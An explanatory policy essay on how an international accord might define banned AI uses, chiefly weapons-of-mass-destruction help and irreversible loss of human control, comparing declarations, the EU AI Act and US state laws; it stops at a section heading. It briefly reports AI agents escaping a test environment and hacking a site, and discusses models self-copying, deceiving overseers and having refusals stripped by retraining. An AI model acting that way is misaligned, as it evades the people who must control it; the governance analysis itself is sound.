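# Defining unacceptable AI uses in an international accord: weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of human control

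## What is proposed, and what governments have agreed so far

An international accord on unacceptable AI uses would be a written agreement in which governments promise never to use AI for certain purposes, never to let AI systems behave in certain ways, and to hold the companies and people under their jurisdiction to the same limits. Scientists, campaign groups and some governments have pressed for an accord of this kind since 2024. Their lists of what to prohibit vary in length, but nearly all include two items. The first is help with weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, on some definitions, others with comparable effects. AI companies and regulators mostly call this group CBRN. The second is an irreversible loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody can regain it.

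An accord can be a treaty or a political declaration. A treaty is binding in international law on the states that join it, called its parties. Parties usually have to pass domestic laws to carry out the treaty, and one party can accuse another of breaking it. A political declaration records what its signatories intend, and a government that later ignores it risks only its reputation. Almost all the agreements that governments have signed so far on the most capable AI systems are political declarations.

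The proposed bans are called red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, defines a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This definition allows no exception for a good cause or a national emergency. It also covers both what people do with AI and what AI systems do themselves, a distinction the World Economic Forum (2025) also makes. A general who hands launch decisions to software crosses a red line on use, while a model that copies itself to outside servers without permission crosses one on behaviour.

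Most proposals are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some highly capable models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. A company can cut off a customer it finds misusing a model on its own servers, but nobody can cut off the users of an open-weight model. A government that promises to prevent a given use has to account for both kinds of model.

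### Three proposals

The idea took its present form in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading scientists from China and the West. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without express human approval and help. They should not act to increase their own power unduly, or substantially increase anyone's ability to design WMD. They should not be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, or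 to keep misleading their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines.

The signatories named loss of control as a danger in their preamble, but that list bans conduct that could lead to it (self-copying, power seeking and deception) rather than loss of control itself. An accord can forbid such precursors in place of the feared outcome.

The scientists also outlined how enforcement might work. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, which could be based on a model's capabilities or on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The statement gives no figures for these thresholds. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their domestic rules up to standard. The burden of proof would be on developers to show that their systems will not cross a line.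 The research organisation FAR.AI reports in its account of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, that the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day and that the officials were enthusiastic. The officials' reaction did not commit them to anything, but it suggests that the subject was open to discussion in Beijing.

Eighteen months later the campaign moved to the United Nations, where the Global Call for AI Red Lines opened at the start of the General Assembly's session in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates (CGTN, 2025). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now has the support of over 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. Its signatories want governments to reach an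 operational, robustly enforced international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

The organisers' own plan for the end of 2026 is more modest. They suggest that either the General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a joint statement launching talks on a treaty. Even if everything had gone to plan, the treaty text would still be unwritten by then.

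The campaign's organisers leave the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, but offer examples without endorsing any of them. One would ban the deployment of AI systems that facilitate the development of WMD or that violate the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. Two others concern human control. The first would forbid systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The second, which they call the termination principle, would forbid systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control over them.

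In the months after the launch the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six risk domains came up independently at every one:

- CBRN uplift, where uplift means how much more someone can achieve with an AI system than with the other means available
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

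The workshop participants had accepted an invitation to discuss red lines, so they were not a random sample, and the campaign's organisers did the counting. Still, the participants included officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan and Canada, along with researchers from frontier AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which covers one of the discussions, has a slightly different list of seven domains. It combines manipulation with children's safety and adds AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The workshops produced agreement on topics, but the report includes a caveat that its specific red lines lack the participants' full consensus.

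The third proposal came from governments. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text on the Finnish president's website lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call stayed open to others, and the newsletter Regroup Playbook later reported that more than 30 countries supported it.

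The timing was partly due to security incidents that summer. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic and Meta had reported break-ins by their own models during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checks by parties that the others comply) and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

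The document contains no bans and does not mention weapons. It treats control as a principle, stating that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the document is not binding, sets up no agency and does not specify the thresholds that would bring states together. Governments would have to negotiate all of that later.

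### What governments have signed

The closest governments have come to describing both dangers in one text is the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May. In it, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They recognised that severe risks could also come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating without human approval.

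This wording is narrower than it first appears. It omits nuclear and radiological weapons, and it doesn't cover help to a state's own weapons programme because the ministers wrote only of non-state actors. Most importantly, the ministers "recognised" risks but prohibited nothing. Their only promise of further action was procedural. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. China took part in the discussions but is not on the list of signatories. A day earlier, 16 AI companies, some of them Chinese, had made a parallel promise to publish frameworks for measuring the risks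 of their own models.

The February 2025 summit in France instead produced a statement on inclusive, open and ethical AI, backed by more than 60 signatories. The United States and Britain did not sign, and a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder national security questions, as HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported. More than two years after Seoul, the Finnish-Norwegian call still refers to capability thresholds without specifying any.

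The most recent declaration is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. Unusually, companies signed it alongside governments. Counts of the signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy of the text, lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The US, China, Google and Meta were not among the signatories on the day of the signing, although the US Treasury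 secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

The Paris text treats CBRN misuse and loss of control as subjects for evaluation. The signatories pledge to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to those two dangers and to cyberattacks. They also pledge to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the models they operate, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies see value in sharing timely information about serious "AI control incidents". The signatories acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and say they want to deal with this without losing the benefits of openness.

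Stanciuc notes that the text sets no shared risk limits, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué had neither a timetable nor sanctions. CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no force. CeSIA helps run the red lines campaign, so it was likely to want more, but the wording supports its complaint. The strictest commitment is to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each government can decide what the standards are. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. That would give the declaration some force, and it resembles what the scientists in Beijing proposed in 2024.

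One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not ban particular capabilities.

### The United States, China and the UN Secretary-General

The two countries that build most of the frontier models have signed neither of the 2026 declarations. At the UN Security Council in September, the US president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI. Days later, President Donald Trump announced voluntary pledges by technology companies to monitor their models internally, use outside auditors and set up independent board oversight. He called the pledges "morally binding". The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion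 column by a technology policy adviser, reports both events. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* also describes the pledges as mainly self-regulation.

The United States does make agreements on AI with China. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on a dialogue in November. They had already said that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The United States seems to object more to a central authority than to agreements between states in general.

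China has signed few agreements, so its position is harder to infer from them. According to the Indian Express column, China regulates AI tightly at home and presents it abroad as a right to development. It prefers to work through the UN and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which many developing countries find attractive. The column's main point is that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, so an accord that covered only Western developers would miss them.

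António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, has pushed hardest for a global text. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, he called on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close of the summit he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one, a much easier request to grant, dpa-AFX reported. A day later he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Outside the military field, though, he is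 asking for a framework to manage risks, which need not include any bans.

The Bridgetown summit aimed to find common principles and methods that states could adapt at home, and adopting a treaty or binding rules was never on the agenda, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Its call to action is mostly about investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But governments do not agree on what to negotiate. At the same meeting, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention and Britain a set of global principles, according to Regroup Playbook.

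As of early December 2026, no internationally agreed list of banned AI uses includes either help with WMD or loss of human control. The closest existing measures address other uses. UNESCO's 193 member states have adopted a non-binding recommendation to prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance by AI, and EU law bans a set of AI applications inside the Union. The red lines campaign has less than four weeks left before its deadline.

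### Two bans without definitions

Support for the two bans is broad, at least in principle. Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed versions of both, and ministers from 27 countries have endorsed a description of both dangers, but each of these texts describes something different.

The IDAIS statement covers WMD in general, the Seoul statement covers only chemical and biological weapons, and the Paris signatories referred to all CBRN weapons. The IDAIS statement concerns help with design, while the Seoul statement covers every step from development to use, as well as delivery systems. The thresholds also differ. Under the IDAIS statement, a system must "substantially" increase someone's ability. Under the Seoul statement, it must "meaningfully assist", and the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* requires only that it "facilitate" development. If a chatbot explains a published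 chemistry paper to a member of a terrorist group, it has facilitated development on a literal reading, but it has probably not increased anyone's ability substantially, and whether it has assisted "meaningfully" is open to dispute. If the same chatbot helps a government laboratory design a new chemical weapon, the IDAIS wording may well cover it, but the Seoul wording does not, because it refers only to non-state actors.

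The texts address different aspects of loss of control. The IDAIS statement lists precursors, the termination principle concerns whether people can switch the system off, the Seoul statement covers a model's ability or tendency to escape oversight, and the Paris Call contains only the phrase "loss of control". Suppose a model could copy itself to other computers but has never done so, and its operator can shut it down at any moment. It has crossed the IDAIS line, which is based on what a system is able to do, but it meets the termination principle because it can be shut down. Under the Seoul statement it might count as a severe risk, depending on a threshold that the ministers left for later. None of these documents contains a test for when a loss of control has become irreversible, although irreversibility is what makes the ban urgent.

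Governments may not be able to leave such matters to technical experts. After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, the states involved have no agreed definition of the weapon. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, trace these seemingly technical disputes to the states' interests in how much a future agreement would cover. A government that argues over "substantially" or "control" may be arguing about which of its own programmes, and which of its companies' products, the ban would cover.

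## What "unacceptable use" can mean

Before governments argue over words like "substantially", drafters have to decide what each ban in an accord applies to. A ban can apply to something people do with AI, a behaviour of the AI system, a capability of the model, an act of development or release, or an outcome. This choice determines who has to comply and whether anyone could detect a breach before people are harmed.

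### Five things a ban can attach to

| The ban attaches to | Who has the duty | When the breach occurs | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use by people | The user, and sometimes the supplier | When someone uses AI for the forbidden purpose | Evidence of conduct and intent, such as logs, messages or a seized computer |
| A behaviour of the system | The developer or operator | When the system acts in the forbidden way | Records of what the system did, or tests that provoke the behaviour |
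| A capability of the model | The developer | When the model becomes able to do the forbidden thing, usually in training | A capability evaluation, meaning a test of what the model can do |
| An act of development or release | The developer | On the day of the training run or the publication | The publication itself, or an inspection if the work is secret |
| An outcome | Whoever the law holds responsible | When the harm happens | Proof that AI contributed to the harm |

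Bans on uses, capabilities and outcomes call for different kinds of enforcement. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) sorted existing bans into these three types in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They point out that a capability ban requires testing before release, a use ban requires policing conduct, and an outcome ban relies on incident reports and liability.

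States also have to choose whether to promise only to forbid something or to promise that it will not happen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI far more capable than people, includes both promises. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of such AI within its borders. Under that wording, a government that tried hard to stop a secret project and failed would still have broken the treaty.

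Campaigners usually work with two categories, uses and behaviours, but they apply "behaviour" to both capabilities and actions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* explains behaviours as what AI systems can do, meaning their capabilities. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay about the same campaign on the OECD's AI policy website, behaviours are actions that a system must never take. A model might be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuse to do so. If a treaty used one word for both the capability and the action, the developer would not know whether the model was legal.

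The difference between a use and a behaviour matters just as much. The OECD essay illustrates it with surveillance. A ban on use would prohibit anyone from deploying AI for mass surveillance of the public, although many systems could do it. A ban on behaviour would require an AI agent to refuse to track a neighbour's movements, even if its owner had a legitimate security reason for asking.

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model in March. The model is very good at biology and useful to vaccine researchers, and it refuses requests for help with weapons. In September a stranger downloads a copy, retrains it to stop refusing, and uses it to produce a dangerous pathogen. In December the stranger releases the pathogen, killing 60 people.

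Under a ban on use ("no one may use AI to develop a biological weapon"), the stranger is in breach from September, but the company never is. The police would need evidence of what the stranger did, which is hard to get when a model's weights are open. A company can log every request to a model it runs on its own servers, but it could not log the stranger's requests because the stranger ran the copy on a private computer.

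A ban on behaviour ("AI systems must never help anyone develop a biological weapon") puts the duty on the company, since software has no legal duties. If the company's model refuses to help, the company appears to comply. If a retrained copy later gives that help, whether the company is in breach depends on whether the copy still counts as its system. The drafters would have to decide that in advance.

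The OECD essay favours a stricter version, in which developers must show before deployment that a system will keep to the limit even when people try to trick it. If that includes people who retrain the model, the company was in breach in March, because it could not have shown that the refusals would survive. The essay concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not offer such proof, and says they should start again. A government that accepted this wording would therefore be agreeing to keep many existing products off the market. Even this version leaves a gap, because the essay's example is a system that never gives detailed bioweapons help to an "unauthorised user", which would still allow an authorised user, presumably in a government laboratory, to get it.

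Under a ban on capability ("no one may possess or supply a model that can give expert help with biological weapons"), the breach happens before March, during training, when the model becomes able to give that help. The company may not find out until it runs tests, and testers would have to switch off the refusals first, since a stranger can do the same. The stranger's conduct doesn't affect whether the ban has been broken. The main objection to the wording is that it also disregards the vaccine researchers' work, even though much of the knowledge that makes the model dangerous makes it useful to them.

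A ban on release ("no one may publish the weights of a model that fails a given safety test") puts the company in breach on the day of publication. This is the easiest breach to prove, because publication is public. The company also has time to run the test beforehand. But the test still has to identify the dangerous models, so the drafters face the same measurement problem as with a capability ban. Bans on development apply earlier and are harder to police, since training runs are out of sight. The draft superintelligence treaty goes further and covers activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, on the ground that nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it.

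Finally, under a ban on outcomes ("no one may cause mass deaths by means of AI"), nobody is in breach until the deaths in December, and nobody ever would have been if the police had arrested the stranger in November. Judging the company's share of the blame would mean comparing what the stranger did with what the stranger could have done without its model. Outcome bans suit harms that a society can survive and compensate. The OECD essay argues that liability and fines cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control, and after such an event there might be no court able to impose them.

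Only bans on capability and release reliably let a regulator act before someone misuses a model, but they do so by forbidding a proxy for the harm. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found its participants divided on red lines for AI systems that do AI research. One participant said that the more concrete the line, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The same is true in biology. A rule that no model may score above 80% on a particular test is easy to apply, but a model that scores 79% may be no safer.

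### The European Union's list

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the fullest list of banned AI uses in binding law. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In outline, the ten practices are:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, in ways likely to cause significant harm
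- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in the same way
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
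- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions
- making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent
- making child sexual abuse material

Fines for violating the EU AI Act's ten bans can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, according to the compliance vendor Modulos. None of the bans concerns weapons or loss of control, and the Act does not apply to systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

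Most of these bans on use also forbid placing a system on the market and putting it into service, so suppliers and users both have duties. The manipulation ban also depends on the outcome, because it applies only where the system distorts someone's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers systems that have this distortion as their objective or their effect, so a supplier can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone.

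The bans also have exceptions. Police may identify people in real time in public places to search for abduction victims or missing persons, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve this first, but in an emergency police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. This ban would not count as a red line under the Global Call's definition, which allows no exceptions. The list also has a geographical limit. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, records the complaint that companies can still export systems they may not sell inside the EU.

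The two newest bans are the most useful precedent for a ban on help with weapons, because the legislators faced a similar problem. A general-purpose image model can produce abusive pictures that its maker never wanted, just as a biology model can help with a weapon. The legislators set different tests for users and for providers, the companies that put systems on the market. A user is in breach only when using the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A provider is in breach if the system is intended to make such material. A provider is also in breach if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", achievable without significant technical modification.

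Under the regulation's explanatory recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability. The recitals also allow for people who legitimately test whether a system will generate child abuse material, where national law gives them a defence. A weapons ban would need a similar exception, because testing whether a system will help with weapons would otherwise violate it.

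If this text prohibited "help with a biological weapon" instead of the forbidden images, it would be hard to say whether the release in March violated it. Weapons help was not the model's purpose, but it was arguably foreseeable, since the company trained the model to refuse it. The stranger had to retrain the model, and if retraining counts as a significant technical modification, the company did not violate the text. If it does not count, the answer depends on whether refusals that one person could remove were ever adequate.

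The recitals mention open-source releases only once, to say that the steps a provider must take after misuse should be reasonable given how it distributed the system. A company that cannot recall its model might therefore have to do less than one that can. That may be acceptable for images, but for pathogens it would put the lightest duty on providers whose releases are hardest to undo.

### How national law compares with the campaign

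In their August 2026 mapping study, Schwab and colleagues examined whether national laws could be used to build an international agreement on red lines. They reviewed 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and concluded that the laws mostly could not be used this way.

Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 apply to a use, 24 to a capability and 13 to an outcome. The red lines debate is largely about capabilities. A regulator can test for these before a model's release, but can enforce a ban on use only after somebody has misused the model. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability bans, and Schwab and colleagues note that these three countries tend to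 write "should" where the EU and Brazil write "shall not".

The gap is widest on the most dangerous subjects. Of the 127 provisions, only one concerns help with CBRN weapons, and none takes effect at a defined capability threshold. Several jurisdictions address loss of control, but their rules cover different things. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. An assessment framework in New South Wales covers real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a duty not to proceed.

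The absolute bans are also weak on detection, since 27 of the 39 name no means of detecting a breach. Most of them come from criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or fear of bad publicity. Conditional bans name a means of detection more often, and they tend to belong to regulatory regimes that already have supervisors. Breaches of absolute bans, the national bans that most resemble red lines in form, are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed.

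These figures probably overstate the gap on weapons. The study left out defence and national security rules, as well as the United States and China. It counted general laws only if they address AI explicitly, which excludes an ordinary law against making biological weapons. But the researchers had little reason to play down the precedents for red lines, since one of them works at The Future Society, which helps to run the campaign.

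### What makes a use unacceptable

Drafters also need grounds for banning a use, and the debate offers four: how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, whether it crosses borders, and whether the use has any legitimate purpose. The Global Call relies on the first three. Its organisers describe red lines as a way to prevent the most severe and potentially irreversible harms, and argue that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would spread beyond one country. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, relies on the fourth. It argues that better design or oversight can reduce some harms, but that others are inherent in a system's purpose, and that red lines are for harms no safeguard can prevent.

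The four grounds often conflict. An engineered pandemic is severe, irreversible for its victims and can cross borders. A social scoring system may ruin lives in one country, but a later government could abolish it, and people in neighbouring countries might never notice it. The case against it rests mainly on its purpose. The biology model has a legitimate purpose and safeguards reduce the danger, so it does not meet the human rights test for a red line. Only the stranger's use of it lacks a legitimate purpose, but that misuse could kill more people than any practice in Article 5.

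The lack of a legitimate purpose is therefore a good reason to ban a use, but not a general-purpose model, since such models rarely have a single purpose. Severity of harm can justify banning either, provided there is a defined threshold.

### The thresholds in California and New York

Two American states have put numbers on severity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, applies to models above a certain compute threshold. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

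- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

An amendment in March 2026 gave New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same figures, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

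The figure of 50 is a drafting choice. The threshold was more than 100 people in an early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and more than 50 in a later one. New York's original threshold was 100 or more, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

Crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal in either state. The laws require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports on their models and to report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York came close to a ban. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). AGORA's *New York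 A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) describes the version that the governor signed that December as still prohibiting such deployments. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced that text. National Law Review lists the new text's main requirements as transparency, safety frameworks, reporting and registration.

The Californian definition would have to change before an accord could use it. The 60 deaths in the biology example exceed the threshold, but two attacks that killed 40 people each would not if they counted as separate incidents. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, unless the other source is an AI model of the same general kind. This exception sensibly stops two companies from each using the other's model as an excuse. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which makes sense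 for a state law. In an accord, the equivalent clause would let every government exempt its own weapons laboratories by declaring their work lawful.

The definition also leaves out irreversibility. If a model copied itself to computers around the world and nobody could ever delete all the copies, California's law would not treat this as a reportable safety incident unless the model had deceived its developer or somebody had suffered harm. Schwab and colleagues cite earlier research which found that neither the Californian nor the European reporting rules have a way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

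### Absolute bans and risk limits

California's threshold specifies how bad an incident must be, but not how likely. "Foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. An accord can address likelihood with an absolute ban, which forbids something however small the chance of harm, or with a risk limit, which permits it until the risk passes a stated level. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the absolute approach to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, and the calculation of risk to the nuclear and aerospace industries.

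Which approach fits depends largely on whether those bound by a rule can be sure of complying with it. A government can accept an absolute ban on using AI to make nerve agents because it can be certain that it is not doing so. A developer can only reduce the chance that its model will help someone make one. An absolute ban on a behaviour therefore tends to become a risk limit once someone asks how much proof is enough. The OECD essay makes this shift within a few pages. It defines red lines as non-negotiable prohibitions, then requires developers to show "with high confidence" that their systems will comply, and ends with the example of nuclear operators proving that failure is extremely improbable.

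One clear advantage of simple prohibitions is that they are easier to trust than risk estimates. A former researcher at a frontier company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A risk estimate is only as trustworthy as the people who make it, and they often have a stake in the result. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI systems, 90 of which provide for self-assessment.

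At Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to limit risk, though they used the language of a ban. As the Global Call quotes it, they undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable". The wording specifies no number of deaths, sum of money or probability, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Several now base them on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, for example, says that it will halt further development of models above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

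### Illustration: a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year

Suppose an accord did set a probability limit, permitting a model only if it adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an event that kills a million people. (These figures are invented.) A model exactly at the limit would cause 100 deaths a year on average, which is a million divided by 10,000.

Experts put the risk from a new model at 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the limit, but they say the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower.

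| Figure used | Chance per year | Average deaths per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | Passes |
| Best estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Passes |
| High end | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Fails, at 10 times the limit |
| Average of the three | About 1 in 3,000 | About 337 | Fails, at over 3 times the limit |

The average fails because the high figure is so much larger than the other two. Two governments acting in good faith could accept the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, one relying on the best estimate and the other on the average. A model would pass on every reading only if its best estimate were 1 in a million or lower, and fail on every reading only if it were above 1 in 100. Between those two figures, which differ by a factor of 10,000, the verdict depends on the choice of method.

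Assessing models one at a time can also allow their combined risk to exceed the limit. If 20 models each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, each would pass based on its best estimate, but their combined risk would be about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit.

Jackson and colleagues do not quantify the uncertainty in real estimates, but they explain why it is large. Reactor engineers can list the ways a plant might fail, estimate the probability of each and combine them, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings where nobody can write a complete list. Most work on catastrophic AI risks is still qualitative, and experts dispute both the scenarios and the numbers. An accord with a numerical limit would therefore have to specify which estimate counts. If the burden of proof is on developers, as the scientists in Beijing proposed, the natural choice is the high end of the range, and the model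 in the illustration would not meet the limit.

### Whose harms belong on the list

Human rights organisations want an accord to cover uses of AI that already hurt people. Global Partners Digital names biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It argues that covering these uses needs no new principle, because human rights law already requires states and companies to respect privacy, equality and free expression. The EU has also turned such concerns into enforceable law, which nobody has yet done for loss of control.

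Others would limit the list to catastrophes. The draft superintelligence treaty covers only one danger, on the ground that the world cannot risk a single failure anywhere. The five red lines from Beijing include neither surveillance nor manipulation of the public.

The Global Call is somewhere in between. Its examples include mass surveillance, but the six domains its workshops converged on do not, though they do include mass manipulation and children's safety. Schwab and colleagues found that the six domains cover 43% of the bans in their study, compared with 54% for the Athens Roundtable's list, which includes human rights and justice. The bans that the six domains miss include eight from Article 5, on matters such as face scraping and live biometric identification. On a strict reading, the six domains therefore omit the largest body of binding AI bans in the study.

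The argument for leaving surveillance out is partly diplomatic. The Global Call's organisers present red lines as the minimum that states can agree on, and governments often carry out the surveillance themselves. Even the EU kept exceptions for police. But the UNESCO recommendation shows that governments will endorse a ban on mass surveillance, at least when it is not binding.

A deeper difficulty is that some bans may need exceptions and others may not. Under human rights law, an interference with someone's rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. This test weighs one interest against another, so it tends to produce bans with exceptions, like the EU's ban on live biometric identification. Help with a pandemic weapon, however, could be banned without exceptions. If a single list covered both and allowed no exceptions, some governments would refuse to sign, and others would sign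 but read their own exceptions into the rights-based bans. They could then do the same with the ban on weapons help. Drafters could avoid this by putting the two kinds of ban in separate parts of the accord, each with its own rule on exceptions, but human rights groups would have reason to object that their part was weaker.

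## How arms control treaties define what they ban

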